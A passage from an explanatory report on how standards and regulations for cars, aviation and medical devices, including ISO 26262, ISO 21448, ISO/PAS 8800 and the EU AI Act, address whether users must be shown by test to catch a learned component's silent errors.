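Engineers may base this rating on judgement, but the standard also describes tests with drivers. Under the standard, which follows an industry code of practice, 20 valid trials per scenario give a basic indication, and 20 successes out of 20 are evidence of 85% controllability at 95% confidence. To support the 90% boundary, engineers would need 29 successes out of 29, by the calculation used earlier for rare usability problems. This is still one of the few standards that describe a numerical test of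 whether users recover from a system's failure.

The test suits failures that drivers can feel, such as a car that brakes for no reason. It is less informative about a driver who has stopped watching the road after months of uneventful driving, because a participant who has just arrived for an experiment will probably be alert.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction in the sense of ISO 26262, because the intended function is inadequate or because people misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. Many failures of learned components are of this kind. For example, a camera and its software can work exactly as designed and still not recognise a person pushing a bicycle. Engineers following the standard look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, change the design or restrict the system's use, and test known and unknown scenarios until the remaining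 risk is acceptable.

The San Antonio crash would fit well within the scope of ISO 21448, because Ford chose the 65 mph cut-off for stationary vehicles, and looking at the central screen for directions is clearly foreseeable misuse. An engineer following the standard should therefore have asked how drivers would behave during those glances and whether the attention monitor would respond. The standard lets the manufacturer decide what evidence would answer these questions, and it does not specify what proportion of drivers must notice an obstacle that the system misses.

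ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI to the other two. Engineers derive safety requirements for the learned component from those for the vehicle, manage the data throughout its life and assemble the evidence in an assurance case. The component's evidence becomes part of a case for the vehicle, much as in the AMLAS method. ISO can issue a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard and with less consensus.

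None of the three is law by itself, though carmakers often write them into contracts with suppliers. UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that assist with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It is binding in countries that apply it, and it requires these systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to issue warnings. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and manufacturers there certify their own cars against federal standards. The NTSB can recommend better attention monitoring after a crash like the one in San Antonio, but it can't require manufacturers to adopt it.

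### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers all three fields, but in different ways. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions.

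A provider could probably claim to have addressed automation bias by printing a warning in the manual, although the experiments described earlier suggest that such a warning would do little. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems in order to choose suitable measures against risk, and a strict authority might argue that human oversight is one of those measures and needs testing too. The Act does not state this outright, so whether providers must test oversight will depend largely on the technical standards.

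The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing those standards. A provider that follows a standard the Commission has formally recognised can presume that its system meets the corresponding part of the Act. The work fell behind schedule, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as a main reason for postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The EU Council gave final approval to the amended rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and they entered into force on 27 July. The duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

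As adopted in 2024, Articles 14 and 15 of the Act apply directly to many medical devices, but not to aircraft and cars. EU bodies must take the same requirements into account when they write rules for aircraft and cars under the existing transport laws. EASA's NPA is the first result in aviation. Medical device manufacturers must satisfy both the Act and the device regulation, which the industry criticises as double regulation.

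The documents described so far have the following status:

| Document | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024 | Only through conditions set for a particular project |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft, comments closed August 2026 | No |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, responses to comments pending in September 2026 | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Under development in June 2026 | No |
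| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft of January 2025 | No |
| FDA guidance on planned changes for AI | Final, December 2024 | No, though a law provides for the plans |
| US regulation on medical image analysers | In force | Yes |
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Published 2018 and 2022 | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | No |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | In force | Yes, where countries apply it |
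| AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | In force, with high-risk duties postponed | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Must manufacturers test whether users catch the errors?

In none of the three fields does a general, binding rule require a manufacturer to show by test that users notice a learned component's silent errors and recover from them. Each field has part of such a requirement:

| | Learned component | Interface and users | The two together | Test that users catch its errors |
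|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Learning assurance | Cockpit design that prevents and tolerates crew errors | User trials of shared understanding | Implied for some Level 2 systems, in guidance only |
| Medicine | Results on independent data, by subgroup | Validation of critical tasks | Reader studies for some imaging software | Only if the manufacturer lists noticing errors as a critical task |
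| Road vehicles | Safety requirements and an assurance case | Analysis of foreseeable misuse | Driver trials in the vehicle | One accepted way to justify a controllability rating, mostly for malfunctions |

Of the three fields, medicine comes closest to requiring tests of people using the system. It has an established test of critical tasks and, for some imaging software, a binding requirement to measure how clinicians perform with the device. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 gives the most explicit numbers, but it lets engineers use judgement instead of a test. Aviation has the most detailed guidance on how people and AI should work together, but its methods for testing this are so far the least settled.

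Regulators have reasons for not demanding a detection rate. In its summary of the guidance for CS 25.1302, EASA notes that it is "impossible to predict the probabilities of error" for a flight crew. A pilot's chance of noticing a mistake varies with fatigue, workload and experience, so a figure from a simulator could give false precision. Aviation authorities therefore prefer to examine whether the design makes errors easy to detect and correct. This unpredictability is a good reason not to put a single number into a fault tree, but a weaker reason not to test. If 12 of 15 pilots in a trial overlooked the same wrong runway, the result would reveal a serious problem whatever the exact rate in service.

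EASA also holds that assurance effort should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. The same principle could apply to reliance on the user. Suppose the ward model's manufacturer needs to reduce undetected misses from 4 to 2 per 1,000 patient-shifts. If it improves the model, it has to prove the improvement on independent data. If it instead assumes that nurses will catch half of the misses, it can claim the same reduction in the safety case and may not have to prove anything. Requiring evidence for improvements to the model but not for assumptions about nurses encourages manufacturers to rely on nurses.

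The industry's main worry is cost. Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* describes concern that complying with EASA's proposals could slow development and make companies less competitive. User tests would add to the burden, especially if every retrained version had to be tested again. Pilots and nurses are expensive participants. A company might reasonably respond by updating its model less often, which could leave known errors in service for longer.

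Formal authority doesn't prevent a pilot from accepting the top option almost every time, though some developers would say that it already answers the concern. Kairós Aeroespacial, whose cockpit software compares options for the crew, told AVweb that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The pilots' organisations ECA and IFALPA want the same division of responsibility. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), they insist that AI must support pilots and not replace them, and that people keep full control and accountability. But they also call for calibrated trust and for training that preserves pilots' core skills, which suggests that they don't regard formal authority as enough.

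A requirement could avoid most of the cost by applying only where a manufacturer relies on users to catch errors. The manufacturer of the ward display would have to run the trial if its safety case depends on nurses catching half of the silent misses, but not if the case holds even when they catch none. It would have to repeat the trial only after changes that could affect the result. A hospital can ask for the results before it signs the purchase contract, without waiting for regulators to adopt such a rule.
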